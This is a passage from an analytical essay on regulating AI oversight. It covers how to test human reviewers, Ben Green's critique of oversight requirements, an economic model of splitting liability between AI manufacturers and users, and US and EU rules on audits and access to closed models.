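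An authority could argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough time to read each case, but it would have no specific figure to cite. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when people recognise automation bias. The Commission's guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 could fill some of this gap.

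A single legal minimum for the share of errors reviewers must catch, such as 60%, would probably work badly. An organisation could meet it by planting obvious errors in the test, and a rate that is acceptable for spelling mistakes could be dangerous for drug doses. A better law would require deployers to test their reviewers on realistic errors, record the result, and repeat the test when the workload or the model changes.

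### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence suggests that people can't do this as the policies expect. The requirement also does harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and cite the human reviewer as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

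The same concern applies to staffing cuts. Hopkins points out that an organisation can increase the volume of work or lose its experienced staff while its risk register still lists "human review".

Green proposes shifting the main safeguard from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising approach.

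Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on reviewers alone. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which cover matters such as accuracy and data quality. This answers the charge that oversight excuses a bad system well, at least if authorities enforce the other requirements. The defense is weaker for Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, because meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside that restriction.

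People also don't always defer to machines. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) cites a study of child protection in which social workers changed their decisions when they had an algorithm's risk score but showed no significant automation bias. It also cites research suggesting that radiologists underuse AI predictions. A reviewer who misses 40% of errors still catches the rest, which is useful as long as nobody treats review as a guarantee.

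The public approval Green proposes suits a benefits agency better than a private hospital or a software company, and an approved system can change when its provider updates the model. But his demand for evidence before adoption is convincing, and an organisation can meet it while keeping human review. His argument is strongest against rules that let an organisation cite a reviewer as a safeguard without measuring what the reviewer catches.

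### Who should pay for a missed error?

In the court cases described earlier, judges punished the lawyers who filed invented citations, not the companies whose models produced them. This seems fair for professionals who sign their work. But Oytana and Obidzinski show that making the user pay for all the harm can be a mistake when the user trusts AI too much.

In one economic model of AI liability, a manufacturer chooses an AI system's accuracy and price. A user decides whether to buy its prediction and how much effort to put into their own judgment, and the resulting decision may harm someone else. If the user knows how accurate the AI is, the best rule makes the user bear all the liability. A user who expects to pay for the AI's errors will pay less for an inaccurate system, so the manufacturer has a financial reason to make it as accurate as it should be.

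When users overtrust a system, its manufacturer has less reason to make it more accurate. Suppose each wrong prediction causes €10,000 of damage, and the manufacturer could cut the error rate from 2% to 1%. That would save users an average of €100 per prediction. But if users believe that error rates are only a quarter of their true level, they will expect to save €25 and will pay no more than that for the improvement. The manufacturer then has no reason to make the improvement if it costs €40 per prediction, although it is worth €100.

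If the manufacturer bears half the liability, it saves €50 and can charge users €12.50 more, and the total gain of €62.50 makes the improvement worthwhile. This example ignores changes in the user's effort. Making the manufacturer bear all of it would raise the gain to €100, but would also remove the user's financial reason to take care.

Oytana and Obidzinski find that a larger share for the manufacturer usually, but not always, brings accuracy closer to the best level. Under some conditions it also leads users to put in more effort, because the value of their judgment depends on how accurate the AI is. But if users overestimate the benefit of investing further in accuracy, the manufacturer will make the system more accurate than is worthwhile.

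The model is about deciding what to do with a prediction. For example, an AI system predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor puts effort into working out whether the patient would benefit from intensive treatment. A reviewer comparing a letter with a transcript is instead looking for errors in the output. The model also assumes that both parties can afford to pay, though a small clinic may not be able to, and that the buyer and the user are the same person. In a hospital, managers buy the system and set the workload, while a clinician reviews the output. A fair split there would need to include the employer, particularly if it had cut the time available for review.

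Oytana and Obidzinski note that the EU extended its product liability law to software in 2024 but in February 2025 withdrew a proposed law specifically on AI liability.

### Audits of frontier developers

US rules on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, deal more directly with the fact that models are closed. The Paypers' November 2026 article on New York's RAISE Act also describes California's law, and Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article covers the Illinois audits. Reuters reported the deadline for the White House commitments in December.

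| Rule | Main requirements | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits of large developers | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
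| White House commitments (voluntary) | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | By 31 December 2026 |

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. It is also unclear from the word "audit" how much access the auditors will get. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework by reading documents and interviewing staff, without running the model. Finding rare failures in the model could require white-box access.

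EU law is more explicit about access, though it gives the power to a regulator. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. It can inspect their premises and data, appoint outside experts, and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day until it complies. The office can use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, but it must publish the main content of its decisions against companies.

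Published frameworks and decisions are of some use to customers, and better testing by developers could prevent some faults. But the laws help little with errors such as a wrong dose in a letter. California's law, for instance, is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A provider fault that made a coding agent read fewer files before each edit would be far below that level.

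Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A vendor of recruitment software built on a closed model could therefore ask the model's developer for more than the public documentation, although the Act doesn't guarantee access to the model's weights.

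The other rule helps the person affected by a decision. In February 2025 the EU's top court ruled that someone subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Rijo notes that a company can't simply refuse by claiming a trade secret, but has to put that claim to the authority or court. A lender that bases its decisions on a closed model will therefore need to know enough about the model to explain them, and should find that out before signing the contract.
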